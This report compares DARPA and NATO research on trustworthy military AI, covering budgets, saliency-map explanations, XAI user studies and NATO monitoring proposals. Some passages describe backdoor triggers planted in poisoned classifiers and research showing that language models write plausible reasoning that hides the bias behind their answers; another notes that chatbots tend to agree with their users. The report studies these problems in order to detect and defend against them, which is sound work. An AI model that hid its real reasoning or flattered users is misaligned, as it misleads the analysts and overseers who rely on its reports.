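The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, apparently for each project, half the upper figure DARPA had mentioned in June. The cap included labour and overheads. Teams had to estimate their computing needs separately, because the programme planned to arrange access to cloud computing and commercial models. That access could be very valuable to a university that can't afford to run experiments on the largest models.

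AI Forge project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part in the pitch stage. Federal research centres and government laboratories, except military academies, can't take part. In these respects, AI Forge is more closed than GARD, which allowed foreign organisations to apply.

DARPA also uses pitches outside AI Forge. Another office scheduled an invitation-only *Pitch Day* for 2 November 2026 to fund short scientific projects that could lead to larger programmes. AI Forge is more unusual in who decides which pitches succeed.

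### Is this NATO's method with American money?

Like the STO, AI Forge chooses its subjects by consensus. It also involves likely users from the beginning. GovSignals lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and the special operations command among the sponsors, so a team could find out early if nobody would use what it planned to build. The STO is trying something similar with its new Capability Coordination Groups.

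Agreement may also have broadened the list of 15 challenges, which ranges from poisoned training data to judging the work of AI scientists, a topic the organisers placed under interpretability. The range suggests that most people at the workshop got something they wanted. Neither DARPA nor NSF has explained how participants settled disagreements, and there is no sign of the formal veto that each nation has in the STO.

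Once the list exists, AI Forge works differently from an STO group. Universities compete for its funding, the council can reject them, and the winners get one year. An STO group gets up to three years, and nobody competes to join. AI Forge also answers only to the US government, so a change in US priorities can end the whole programme, whereas an STO group can lose its French member and still have the others.

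AI Forge also has less built-in independence than GARD. The body that chooses the projects will watch the final demonstrations and has some interest in finding that it chose well. Companies that helped define the challenges may later sell systems covered by the new tests. DARPA tells them that taking part is a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI.

There is a good argument for involving these companies, because outside researchers can't easily study the most capable models without their help. But GARD separated the people who built defences from those who tested them. AI Forge could restore some of that separation by paying an outside group to repeat each project's main experiment.

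### Where AI Forge stands

The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In August 2026 the programme's site listed no active projects and no published results. By late November it still listed no awards, though the council may have chosen winners without announcing them.

The agreed list had already shrunk from 15 challenges to nine for the second round, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, which also adds assurance as a fourth field. Judging the work of AI scientists has moved from interpretability to assurance. The government standards centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

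The list of 15 subjects shrank by two-fifths within months, which suggests that the January agreement was fairly loose, or that the organisers found 15 too many for a handful of awards a year. The cut also shows how quickly AI Forge can change direction. By comparison, an STO task group that started in January 2026 would still have about two years left on its original subject.

In late November, the site still listed 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule. Because each award is followed by 12 months of work, the first teams probably won't have final results to demonstrate before the second half of 2027.

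## How much does each spend, and what does the money buy?

DARPA has to justify its programmes to Congress every year, so some of its spending on trustworthy AI is public to the nearest thousand dollars. NATO publishes audited accounts for the STO, but they leave out the largest cost of a task group, its experts' time. Any comparison therefore requires an estimate of that cost, which depends heavily on the assumptions used.

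### Two DARPA programmes over three years

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives yearly sums for XAI, the explanation programme, and Assured Autonomy, the programme on safety evidence for vehicles with learned components. DARPA funded both from a budget line for applied research on computing and communications. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2018 began in October 2017.

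| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019, after Congress's changes | Fiscal 2020, requested | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 | 62.33 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 | 58.77 |
| Both | 33.15 | 36.35 | 51.60 | 121.10 |
| All of DARPA's AI research under this line | 69.20 | 96.86 | 161.17 | 327.23 |

DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and a president's request of $5.039 billion for 2027. Even at the higher funding requested for 2020, the two programmes together would make up just over 1% of the 2026 budget.

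Congress can change the amount the president requests. In fiscal 2019, it took $15.35 million off this budget line in general cuts and added $25 million for AI. DARPA planned to spend the added money on AI work other than XAI and Assured Autonomy, such as software that finds patterns in sequences of events.

For 2020, DARPA wanted 38% more for XAI and 46% more for Assured Autonomy, partly to pay for testing. XAI's teams had been testing their prototypes on problems they chose themselves, but the government would now choose the problems. Assured Autonomy's teams would test their methods on several kinds of autonomous vehicles and aircraft that interested the military.

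The $62.33 million for XAI leaves out the parts of fiscal 2017 and 2021 that the four-year programme also covered, according to Gunning and Aha's dates. If those two part-years together cost about as much as 2019, and Congress granted the 2020 request in full, XAI cost roughly $80 million.

The table has no rows for DARPA's other three programmes. AIQ, on mathematical guarantees of what a model can do, and SABER, on attacking military AI to find its weaknesses, didn't exist in March 2019. GARD was basic research, which DARPA generally budgets on separate lines. The dates for GARD and AIQ show which years' budgets are relevant. GARD's research was due to start in December 2019 and, according to DefenseScoop (2024), to wind down in fiscal 2024. AIQ was paying for research by fiscal 2025, since SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a contract for SRI International,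 a research institute in California, on 15 May 2025.

Spending has also become harder to track from year to year because DARPA has been rearranging its budget. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a page in a database of US government spending, shows a request of zero for fiscal 2026 on the line that had paid for XAI and Assured Autonomy. DARPA was still funding such research, and awarded SABER contracts in 2026. According to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a new line with a request of $360.5 million brings together basic research that DARPA used to fund under other headings. Anyone adding up a programme's cost has to check whether its funding has moved to another line.

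### What one team gets

DARPA's contracts with single teams vary a good deal. HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, won an Assured Autonomy contract in May 2018 worth up to $12.6 million over six years and four months, according to HigherGov. The contract funded work on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its job. About $1.5 million was unused when the contract ended, so HRL probably received closer to $11 million.

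BAE Systems, a British-owned arms company, won a $3.9 million SABER contract for tools and techniques to assess how vulnerable the military's AI systems are to attack (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026)). Intel described its GARD project with the Georgia Institute of Technology only as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

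HRL's maximum averages about $2 million a year, not far above the $1.5 million AI Forge allows for a one-year project. Budgets of this size can support several full-time researchers at each university or company DARPA funds. XAI and Assured Autonomy cost tens of millions because DARPA paid many such teams at once, along with the people who tested their work.

### What NATO's accounts cover

The STO spent €45.2 million in 2024, up 17% from €38.5 million the year before, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). The alliance's auditors found nothing wrong with the accounts. The money goes through three bodies: the maritime research centre CMRE, the Chief Scientist's office in Brussels, and the Collaboration Support Office near Paris, which runs the task groups' programme.

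| Part of the STO | Spending in 2024, millions of euros | Staff at the end of 2024 | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRE | 32.80 | 148 | Customers |
| Collaboration Support Office | 10.02 | 50 | Contributions from NATO members |
| Office of the Chief Scientist | 6.85 | 9 | Contributions from NATO members |
| Payments between the three | −4.44 | | |
| Whole STO | 45.23 | 207 | |

CMRE, an ocean laboratory, does about two-thirds of the spending, so the accounts mostly cover its work. The centre earned €36.4 million from its services in 2024, about €4.4 million of it from the STO's other two offices and the rest from outside customers, including industry and public bodies. Allied Command Transformation is clearly a large customer, because it owed most of what other NATO bodies had yet to pay. CMRE took in €3.7 million more than it spent and kept the surplus in its reserves, which help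 pay to maintain its two ships. It had filled only 142 of its 219 customer-funded posts.

The other two offices matter more for AI because they support and steer the collaborative programme. Their income from member countries rose by about 30% in 2024, but they left €1.2 million of their authorised money unspent, partly because three of the 12 posts in the Chief Scientist's office were empty. The unspent money goes back to the member countries.

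The Collaboration Support Office handles a lot of research with very little money. NATO STO's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (2022 Highlights Report)* counts more than 300 activities in 2022, and NATO STO reported over 400 in both 2023 and 2024. Divided evenly among over 400 activities, the office's €10 million would give each at most €25,000 a year. Divided among the programme's roughly 5,000 scientists, it would give each about €2,000. These sums can pay for administration, meetings and publishing, but not for the research itself.

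### Why a task group has no price

The STO's accounts leave out the experts' salaries and some of the costs of its three permanent bodies. Member countries lend military staff to all three, and the Italian navy crews the research ships, but under the STO's accounting policy NATO records no value for either. The host countries also provide the buildings free or for a nominal charge.

Task group members must also get most of their travel money from home. The entire STO spent €1.15 million on travel in 2024, including its own staff's trips. Divided among 5,000 scientists, that would be €230 each, which wouldn't pay for many flights or hotel stays.

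The costs are widely scattered, as with SET-322, a group that compared ways of tracking targets and combining data from several sensors. It brought together specialists from 12 countries and two NATO agencies for three years and held its last meeting in Portsmouth in March 2026, according to CS Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research*. Working out its cost would mean asking every employer how many days its staff spent on the group, and many of those days probably appear in the accounts only as ordinary salaries.

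### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration, because the real ones aren't public. Suppose a task group has 15 experts, about one for each country and agency in SET-322, and each gives it a tenth of their working time for three years. A year of one expert's time costs the employer $250,000, including overheads. The cost of the group's time is then

15 × 0.1 × 3 × $250,000 = $1,125,000,

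which pays for 4.5 person-years of work. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Illustration | Experts | Share of their time | Person-years over three years | Cost of a person-year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 8 | 5% | 1.2 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Middle case | 15 | 10% | 4.5 | $250,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Large group | 30 | 20% | 18 | $300,000 | $5,400,000 |

If the 15 experts meet twice a year and each trip costs $2,500, travel adds $225,000 to the total over the three years. The group's equal share of the Collaboration Support Office's spending would add at most about $81,000 in that time, assuming $1.08 to the euro. In the middle case, NATO's own budget covers only about 6% of the cost.

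In the middle case, a task group costs less than a third as much as BAE's SABER contract, about a tenth as much as HRL's, and less than a fiftieth of XAI's three-year sum. A large, busy group could cost more than BAE's contract, but still less than a tenth of XAI's sum. The cost of a task group is very uncertain, but it is probably closer to that of one DARPA team than to that of a whole programme.

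The same money also buys different kinds of work at NATO and DARPA. An expert who gives a tenth of a working year has about 22 days for the group. Two three-day meetings with travel could take eight or ten of them, leaving perhaps two or three weeks for reading, running tests and drafting a chapter. A DARPA contractor with $1,125,000 could instead put four or five engineers on one problem full time for a year. That would be much better for building software, but it would be a poor way to find out how a dozen countries test theirs.

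### Adding the hidden time to NATO's side

The STO's audited spending for 2024 was about $49 million at the same exchange rate, so DARPA's 2026 budget is almost 90 times as large. This ratio exaggerates the difference because DARPA's budget pays for most of its researchers and the STO's doesn't.

If 5,000 scientists each gave the STO a tenth of their time, they would contribute 500 person-years a year, worth $125 million at the rate used above. That is more than ten times what the Collaboration Support Office spends. Adding that $125 million to the audited figure would lower the ratio to about 25 to one. The ratio would be about 39 to one if they gave a twentieth of their time, and about 14 to one if they gave a fifth.

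DARPA spends far more than NATO in every version of the comparison, but relying on the published budgets could overstate its lead by a factor of two to six. The ratios also cover all the research at both organisations, and neither publishes a total for trustworthy AI alone.

### Costs that neither budget captures

Task groups depend on research their members have done at home. A laboratory that joins a group on tracking may bring an algorithm that took its staff five years to develop, along with recordings from expensive flight trials. The worked example includes only the 22 days a year its expert spends on the group. If the country would have developed the algorithm anyway, sharing it with NATO costs almost nothing extra, so the earlier work can be left out. But a country starting from scratch couldn't get the same result for the price of a few weeks' work, so an estimate of its costs would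 have to include the earlier work too.

DARPA's teams build on earlier work as well, much of it done by universities with other funding. Both sides can count the same work if an American researcher develops a method under a DARPA contract and then presents it to an STO group.

Secrecy also limits both sets of figures. DARPA's 2019 exhibit and the STO's accounts are unclassified, and NATO STO says its report on the 2024 programme covers only the part it can release publicly. Research on the weaknesses of particular weapons is most likely to be missing, because a test that shows how to fool a real targeting system would also help an enemy. That could leave a serious gap in the figures for trustworthy AI.

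These sums alone are not enough to judge value for money. If a $1.1 million task group persuaded 12 countries to adopt a common test for tracking software, and each saved $100,000 by not developing its own, the total saving of $1.2 million would exceed the group's cost. A programme like XAI would need much larger benefits to cover its cost, but a method that prevented one serious accident with an expensive aircraft could provide them. Checking either case would require records of how armed forces used the results and an estimate of what they would have spent without them.

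## What did each learn about explaining a model's decisions?

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA's XAI teams built many kinds of explanation and tested them on about 12,700 people. The explanations helped with some tasks and hindered others. NATO's groups have published little experimental work on the subject. Their most useful contribution so far is a proposal about who in a military organisation should oversee its AI.

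### Three ways to explain a model

When DARPA planned XAI, more accurate models seemed to be harder to understand. A decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of learned calculations, is often more accurate, but people can't tell from those calculations why it made a decision. Gunning and Aha drew this trade-off as a "notional" chart, so it showed a working assumption rather than measurements. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without much loss of accuracy, and it identified three strategies for building them.

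**Interpretable models** are built so that people can follow how they work. The drone's software might first detect whether a vehicle has a tube on its back, then count its axles, then apply a short list of rules. The software calculates its answer with these rules, so they are an accurate account of that step. But it may still detect the tube with a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

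**Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but either changes it to learn features people recognise or trains a second network to produce explanations. The second network works much like software that captions photographs, and can produce an easily read sentence such as "launcher, because of the long tube". However, it may have learned what good explanations sound like rather than what the first network did.

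**Model induction** explains a model without changing it. Researchers alter its inputs, watch how its outputs change, and infer a simpler account of its behaviour. This works even if a supplier refuses to reveal the model's internals, a common problem for armed forces that buy software. The account is only an approximation, though, and may be wrong for inputs the researchers didn't try.

### How RISE makes a saliency map

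RISE is a well-known example of model induction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published it in *RISE* (2018). They were at Boston University, which belonged to the XAI team led by the University of California, Berkeley. RISE hides random parts of a photograph, runs the model on what is left and records the score for the label in question. It repeats this thousands of times. A part of the photograph gets a high value on the saliency map if the score tends to be high when that part is visible.

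The value for a region *r* is

*S*(*r*) = (1 / *Np*) × Σ *s*(*x* ⊙ *m*ᵢ) × *m*ᵢ(*r*),

where the sum runs over all the masks and

- *x* is the photograph, *m*ᵢ is the *i*-th mask, and *x* ⊙ *m*ᵢ is the photograph with the masked parts hidden
- *s* is the model's score for the label, here "missile launcher", between 0 and 1
- *m*ᵢ(*r*) is 1 if the mask leaves region *r* visible and 0 if it hides it
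- *N* is the number of masks, and *p* is the chance that a mask leaves a given region visible.

*Np* is roughly the number of times that region *r* was visible, so *S*(*r*) is roughly the model's average score on those occasions.

Suppose a photograph of a launcher has only four regions: the tube, the cab, the wheels and some palm trees. Each mask leaves two of them visible, which gives six possible masks. The table shows made-up scores for two classifiers.

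| Visible regions | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Tube and cab | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Tube and wheels | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Tube and trees | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cab and wheels | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cab and trees | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wheels and trees | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Here *N* is 6 and *p* is one half, so *Np* is 3. For classifier A, the tube's value is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. The values for the cab, wheels and trees are 0.47, 0.40 and 0.33. The trees' value is above zero because they were sometimes visible together with the tube. The average score over all six masks is 0.5, and only the tube's value is above that, so an analyst would correctly conclude that the tube matters most.

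Real photographs need far more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues divided the picture into a coarse grid, typically seven cells by seven, then enlarged each mask to soften its edges. A grid of 49 cells has about 563 trillion possible masks, so they used a random sample of 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. With 4,000 masks, a computer that scores 100 pictures a second would need 40 seconds to explain one alarm, and about 40 minutes to explain the 60 or so alarms from the road with 1,000 vehicles. An analyst could wait that long when reviewing a mission, but not while the drone was still overhead.

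### What the map leaves out

Classifier B in the table produces the same map as classifier A, with scores of 0.80 for the tube, 0.47 for the cab, 0.40 for the wheels and 0.33 for the trees. But if the software raises an alarm at any score above 0.4, classifier B identifies a vehicle with only its cab and wheels visible as a launcher, and classifier A does not. B would therefore probably raise more false alarms about ordinary trucks. RISE tested the cab and wheels together, but the averaging hid the result.

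Every number on a saliency map can thus be correct while the map still leaves out what the analyst most needs to know. The hidden patches are another weakness, because a truck with a blank square over its cab looks like nothing in the training photographs, and the model's score may partly reflect the square itself.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their maps by deleting pixels, starting with those the maps marked as most important, and measuring how fast the model's score fell. A steep fall shows that the model depends on the pixels the map marked, but XAI needed experiments on people to find out whether seeing the map helps a person make a better decision.

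### How DARPA tested explanations

Eleven XAI teams developed explainable systems. Five worked only on data analysis, where an analyst picks out important items from a large collection of images, video and text. Three worked only on autonomy, where an operator directs vehicles on simulated missions, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

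The first phase began in May 2017 and was to last 18 months, followed by a second phase of 30 months. The first formal tests took place in autumn 2018. Gunning and Aha acknowledged that it would be convenient to measure an explanation's quality automatically, but insisted that it depends on how much the explanation helps a person. The psychology team therefore broke the effect on users into parts that researchers could measure separately:

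- whether users find the explanation clear and useful
- whether they form a correct mental model, meaning an idea of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do
- whether they make better decisions
- whether they rely on the system when they should and doubt it when they should.

A team could score well on the first measure and badly on the last. Users may like an explanation that misleads them.

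The evaluation plan had four conditions. Three groups of users would work with the explainable system, seeing its full explanations, partial explanations or none. A control group would use one of the best current models that had not been redesigned to be explainable. This comparison was needed because the redesign might make a model less accurate. Suppose analysts decide correctly 70% of the time with the ordinary model, 68% with the explainable model when its explanations are off, and 75% when they are on. The explanations then improve the analysts' accuracy by seven percentage points, but replacing the ordinary model improves it by only five.

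### What the users did

The programme's main results are in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, a DARPA programme manager. Turek reports about 12,700 participants across the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment in person or by video. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked alone, many of them on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

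Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. This is the least surprising result and probably the least important for a commander, since we can infer little about users' accuracy from their preferences.

Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough. An analyst who can recognise a launcher at a glance gains nothing from a map of the pixels that most influenced the model's decision. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. If each explanation takes 30 seconds to read, an analyst with 60 alarms spends half an hour reading explanations. Designers therefore have to find tasks that are hard enough for explanations to help but leave users enough time and attention to read them.

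Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases. This is encouraging because human checks matter most in those cases, but the user doesn't know in advance which cases they are. On the drone's road, five in six alarms are false, so an analyst who reads every explanation will often catch a mistake. If only one alarm in a hundred were false, the analyst would read about a hundred explanations for each mistake caught, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

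The teams also found that their measures could change over time. Results from short experiments may therefore not hold later, because a user who finds saliency maps helpful in the first hour may ignore them after a month or learn to read them better.

One experiment tested users' mental models directly. Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in chest X-rays. The software explained its answer by showing other X-rays it had learned from. A method based on a mathematical theory of teaching chose the X-rays most likely to give the user a correct idea of how the model would decide. Participating radiologists predicted the software's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition.

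This is a good result on the mental-model measure. A doctor who can predict what the software will do has a chance of noticing when it does something odd. But the result doesn't show that the doctors' diagnoses improved, and predicting the software's mistakes is useful only if the doctor recognises them as mistakes.

The Berkeley team also let users correct a self-driving car with written rules, which gave the software knowledge about the world that it had missed in training. Turek reports that this improved safety and that it raised users' trust much more than explanations alone did. The safety gain matters more, since higher trust is only good if the system is trustworthy. An operator might similarly write a rule telling the drone's software to ignore tubes on farm vehicles.

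The number of participants is impressive, but the studies provide limited evidence about war. Large online studies can detect small effects and are cheap to repeat, but most of their participants had no military training, weren't tired from a night shift and had no reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. The 1,900 supervised participants are more likely to have understood the task, but they were volunteers rather than intelligence analysts.

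### Explanations for developers

Some of XAI's clearest gains didn't involve the final user. Guided Zoom, another method from the Berkeley team, uses explanations to correct a classifier's mistakes. For each of several likely labels the classifier proposes, Guided Zoom finds the part of the picture that supports the label and compares it with the evidence for that label in the training pictures. If the classifier identifies an aircraft as one variant because of its tail, but the tail doesn't look like that variant's tail in the training pictures, Guided Zoom can choose another label.

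Turek gives accuracy figures for three collections of photographs whose categories are easy to confuse.

| Photographs | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Mistakes per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | From 177 to 150 |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | From 131 to 117 |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | From 125 to 111 |

The improvement for aircraft is 1.4 percentage points, which removes about one mistake in nine. This modest but useful gain counts against the assumption that explainability has to reduce accuracy. But it isn't evidence that explanations help people, because the software uses the explanation directly and no analyst needs to see it.

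Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used explanations to find poisoned classifiers. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured square, makes it give a wrong answer. The Carnegie Mellon tool produces altered pictures that show what the trigger might look like, and a person then tests the possible triggers. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than existing automated detectors. The team also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier, because they don't need the exact trigger.

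Developers like these have time to study an explanation and the skill to test whether it is right, while a drone operator often has neither. XAI aimed to help operators, but its methods may have suited developers better.

The software company Kitware gathered the teams' work into the XAI Toolkit, an open collection of software, papers and reports. It includes a library for making saliency maps with methods such as RISE. The library separates the step that alters the picture from the step that turns the resulting scores into a map, so a developer can try a different kind of mask without rewriting the rest. It can also make maps for object detectors, which find and outline several vehicles in one picture instead of giving the whole picture one label. A laboratory can use the toolkit on its own model, but it still has to run its own tests with users.

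### Two plans that XAI dropped

DARPA originally wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model. The model would have predicted how well a user would understand the system, given an explanation and a description of that user. Researchers could then have compared hundreds of explanations on a computer and tested only the best ones on people. In their 2021 review of the programme in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that this proved too ambitious. The team instead produced descriptive models, which list the steps in understanding an explanation but can't predict how well a user will understand the system.

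The team's other work was still useful. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists what he and his colleagues Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller published, including a large review of earlier research, a paper on lessons from software tutors, and recommendations for testing people and AI together. The team kept publishing on the subject after XAI ended, including a 2023 paper on the minimum rigour such tests need. Its members seem to have concluded that improving experiments was more realistic than finding a formula to replace them.

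DARPA also dropped its plan for common test problems in the second phase. The developers continued to test their systems on different tasks with different users, so nobody can use XAI's results to rank its 11 teams. A method that helped people understand a computer game can't be compared directly with one that helped radiologists read X-rays, even if both teams reported a ten-point improvement. Choosing a single task for such varied work would have been hard, but two or three shared tasks might have been enough.

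The lack of shared problems was a serious loss for XAI, whose structure was supposed to make comparison easy. The laboratory that served as its independent evaluator could mainly check that each team had run a sound experiment. GARD, DARPA's programme on deception, also had a separate testbed team, but it used common measures to evaluate its defences.

There is still no accepted standard for comparing explanation methods. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of how software presents explanations, notes that researchers haven't agreed on a precise definition of a good explanation. According to several studies it cites, most work in the field relies on the researchers' own intuition instead.

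### What NATO's groups have published

NATO's 2022 review shows that the STO recommends explainable AI. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best paper award at the STO's symposium on AI for hybrid operations, gives one reason: accountability is likely to become a requirement for military systems. Commanders would then have to document why their system recommended particular actions based on data from particular sensors.

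An investigator can spend a week reconstructing what the drone saw, and needs a record of the exact software version and sensor data. An analyst with seconds to decide needs one or two facts that can change the decision. XAI's planners recognised both needs, but most of its published findings are about the person using the system.

The most detailed recent NATO paper comes from IST-210, the STO's 2025 research symposium on military AI. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, proposes that people and AI should analyse data together through interactive charts and maps. Visual analytics software lets a person explore data through pictures, for example by clicking on a warning to see which sensor it came from. The seven authors work for institutions in six countries and for NATO's communications agency. They call the work a position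 paper, and it has no measurements, participants, prototype or comparison with existing tools.

The authors are surprisingly sceptical about explanations, given that their organisation recommends them. They write that explanations are often "only a necessary crutch for the end user", because people want tools they can rely on without checking. They make an exception for complex, high-stakes decisions, where questioning the AI could save a life. Even then, they say, designers must include explanation from the start, not add it later to compensate for an unreliable model.

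Lavigne and colleagues also doubt that developers can check a military AI system by themselves. A developer may not know how the armed forces will use the software, and secrecy rules may forbid telling them. Soldiers know how the software will be used but don't understand how it works. The paper therefore recommends an arrangement borrowed from computer security. Large organisations have operations centres that monitor their networks for attacks, so that ordinary users and software makers don't have to, and these centres could monitor AI systems too.

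In the drone example, staff at such a centre might notice that launcher alarms had tripled since the aircraft moved to a sandy region. They could compare the new photographs with the training data, suspect that the classifier depended on sand, and return to an earlier version while engineers retrained it. No single analyst would have seen enough alarms to notice the pattern. The proposal also relieves the busiest person of the burden of explanation, which fits XAI's finding about mental effort.

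Today's security software, according to the paper, often sends staff an alert with only the suspicious signal and no context. The paper recommends that designers start by asking what information is needed, what the user is looking for, what the user wants to achieve, and what conclusions the display can support. A specialist investigating an attack and an administrator keeping a network running would then get different displays.

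These ideas are sensible, but no one has shown that they work. The operations centre could become overloaded or lack people who understand both AI and the weapon system. Its staff would also need data from the front line, which may arrive late or not at all during a war. Lavigne and colleagues list testing on military data and scenarios among the remaining tasks.

NATO's closest equivalent to XAI's user studies is probably the trial of ANTICIPE, the decision aid that IST-192 tested in a 2023 exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) sponsored the experiment to learn how the prototype affected decisions in a headquarters, and how staff used it to develop and monitor the list of information their commander most needed. Unlike XAI's online volunteers, the participants were doing realistic staff work. NATO's public summary gives no figures, and even with figures, a trial of the whole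 tool would not show what its explanations added unless some staff used it without them.

NATO also carried out a survey on human-autonomy teaming, the study of how people and partly independent machines work together. IDEaS (2025), the agenda of a defence symposium held in Brussels that September, lists a 15-minute presentation of the survey by Commander Joseph Geeseman of the US Navy, but doesn't include the questions or answers. According to IDEaS's list of speakers, Geeseman co-chairs a specialist team on the subject under a NATO group for uncrewed aircraft, so the survey may not be STO work. A survey can show what operators want from an explanation, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

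### Explanations that mislead

Researchers outside both organisations have since found more reasons for caution. The first concerns faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches what the model did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues erased what a network had learned by replacing its settings with random numbers. The saliency maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those maps mostly highlighted edges in the picture, and an analyst might have found them convincing because people also look at the edges of a vehicle.

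RISE wasn't among the methods in that test. It is less prone to this fault because it uses only the model's scores, which generally change when the model is scrambled. It can still hide important differences in behaviour, as with classifiers A and B.

Explanations in words can be harder to check. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave chatbots multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. For example, a military assistant that had mostly seen reports about launchers that week could wrongly identify another vehicle as a launcher and justify the answer without mentioning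 those reports.

This weakens one of the claims for visual analytics. Lavigne and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous for intelligence analysts who need to consider rival explanations. They suggest showing which sources the AI favoured and how it reached its conclusions. That will work if the software records the sources the AI actually used, but not if the display shows only the chatbot's own description of its reasoning.

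People can also rely too much on an AI even when its explanations are faithful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and people with explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Later experiments have had mixed results, but the average benefit of adding explanations to an AI's answers appears small.

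A short calculation shows why this could be hard to notice in testing. Suppose every vehicle is either a truck or a launcher. The AI is right with probability *a*. Analysts keep a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Suppose that analysts who see no explanations keep 90% of the model's right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that persuasive explanations raise the first figure to 98% but lower the second to 20%.

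| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without explanations | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| Analysts with persuasive explanations | 82.4% | 59.0% |

Explanations look harmless or even slightly helpful when tested only under normal conditions. But when bad weather or an enemy makes the AI much less accurate, analysts with explanations do far worse than those without.

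XAI's planners knew about this risk, which is why they spoke of appropriate trust rather than just trust. Their finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong seems to conflict with that of Bansal and colleagues, but both can be true because explanations differ. One that shows the model focused on palm trees exposes a mistake, while a fluent argument for the wrong label hides it. The Berkeley team's plan to choose explanations using a model of the user's beliefs could lead to either result, since tailoring an explanation may make it easier to believe as well as easier to understand.

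### What DARPA still considers unsolved

Five years after XAI ended, AI Forge's original list of research challenges covered many of the same questions. In its guide, DARPA sets five interpretability challenges and calls for moving from explanations in routine settings to "operational interpretability", which has to work for people on a mission and prove useful in realistic tests.

The first is to find out which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and how they will behave under stress. RISE can show that hiding the tube lowers the launcher score, but not which part of the network detects tubes or what that part will do in fog. DARPA has funded causal work before, in XAI, where Charles River Analytics looked inside networks for concepts that people recognise, then added or removed them and measured the effect. Gunning and Aha report that the company had already applied this to image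 classifiers and to systems that learn by trial and error. In 2026 the guide still describes recent advances in causal methods as "academic proofs-of-concept", so making them work on large models in real use has evidently been much harder than demonstrating them.

The second is to trace failures that appear only after many steps, and to do so without access to the model's internals. A drone might misread a landmark early in its flight, save the wrong position and send a faulty report 40 minutes later. A saliency map for the last photograph would not show the earlier mistake. DARPA wants tools that keep reliable records throughout, so that investigators can find that mistake and decide who was responsible. The Dutch-published NATO paper on hybrid warfare called for similar records.

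The third challenge is to produce explanations automatically for different users and kinds of data, because experts can't study every output by hand. DARPA fears that unfaithful explanations would create "a dangerous sense of over-trust", so it wants continuous checks on them. One check is to edit the feature named in the explanation out of the picture and see whether the model's decision changes, but this can mislead if the model uses two features and either one is enough for the decision.

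The fourth concerns AI agents. An agent's goals, plans, use of other software and memory can each go wrong, so operators must be able to trace all of them. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints", patterns that point to a common type of failure or to a particular part of the agent's training. XAI's autonomy teams worked on a related problem, explaining the actions of simulated vehicles, but today's agents can use many more tools and act for much longer.

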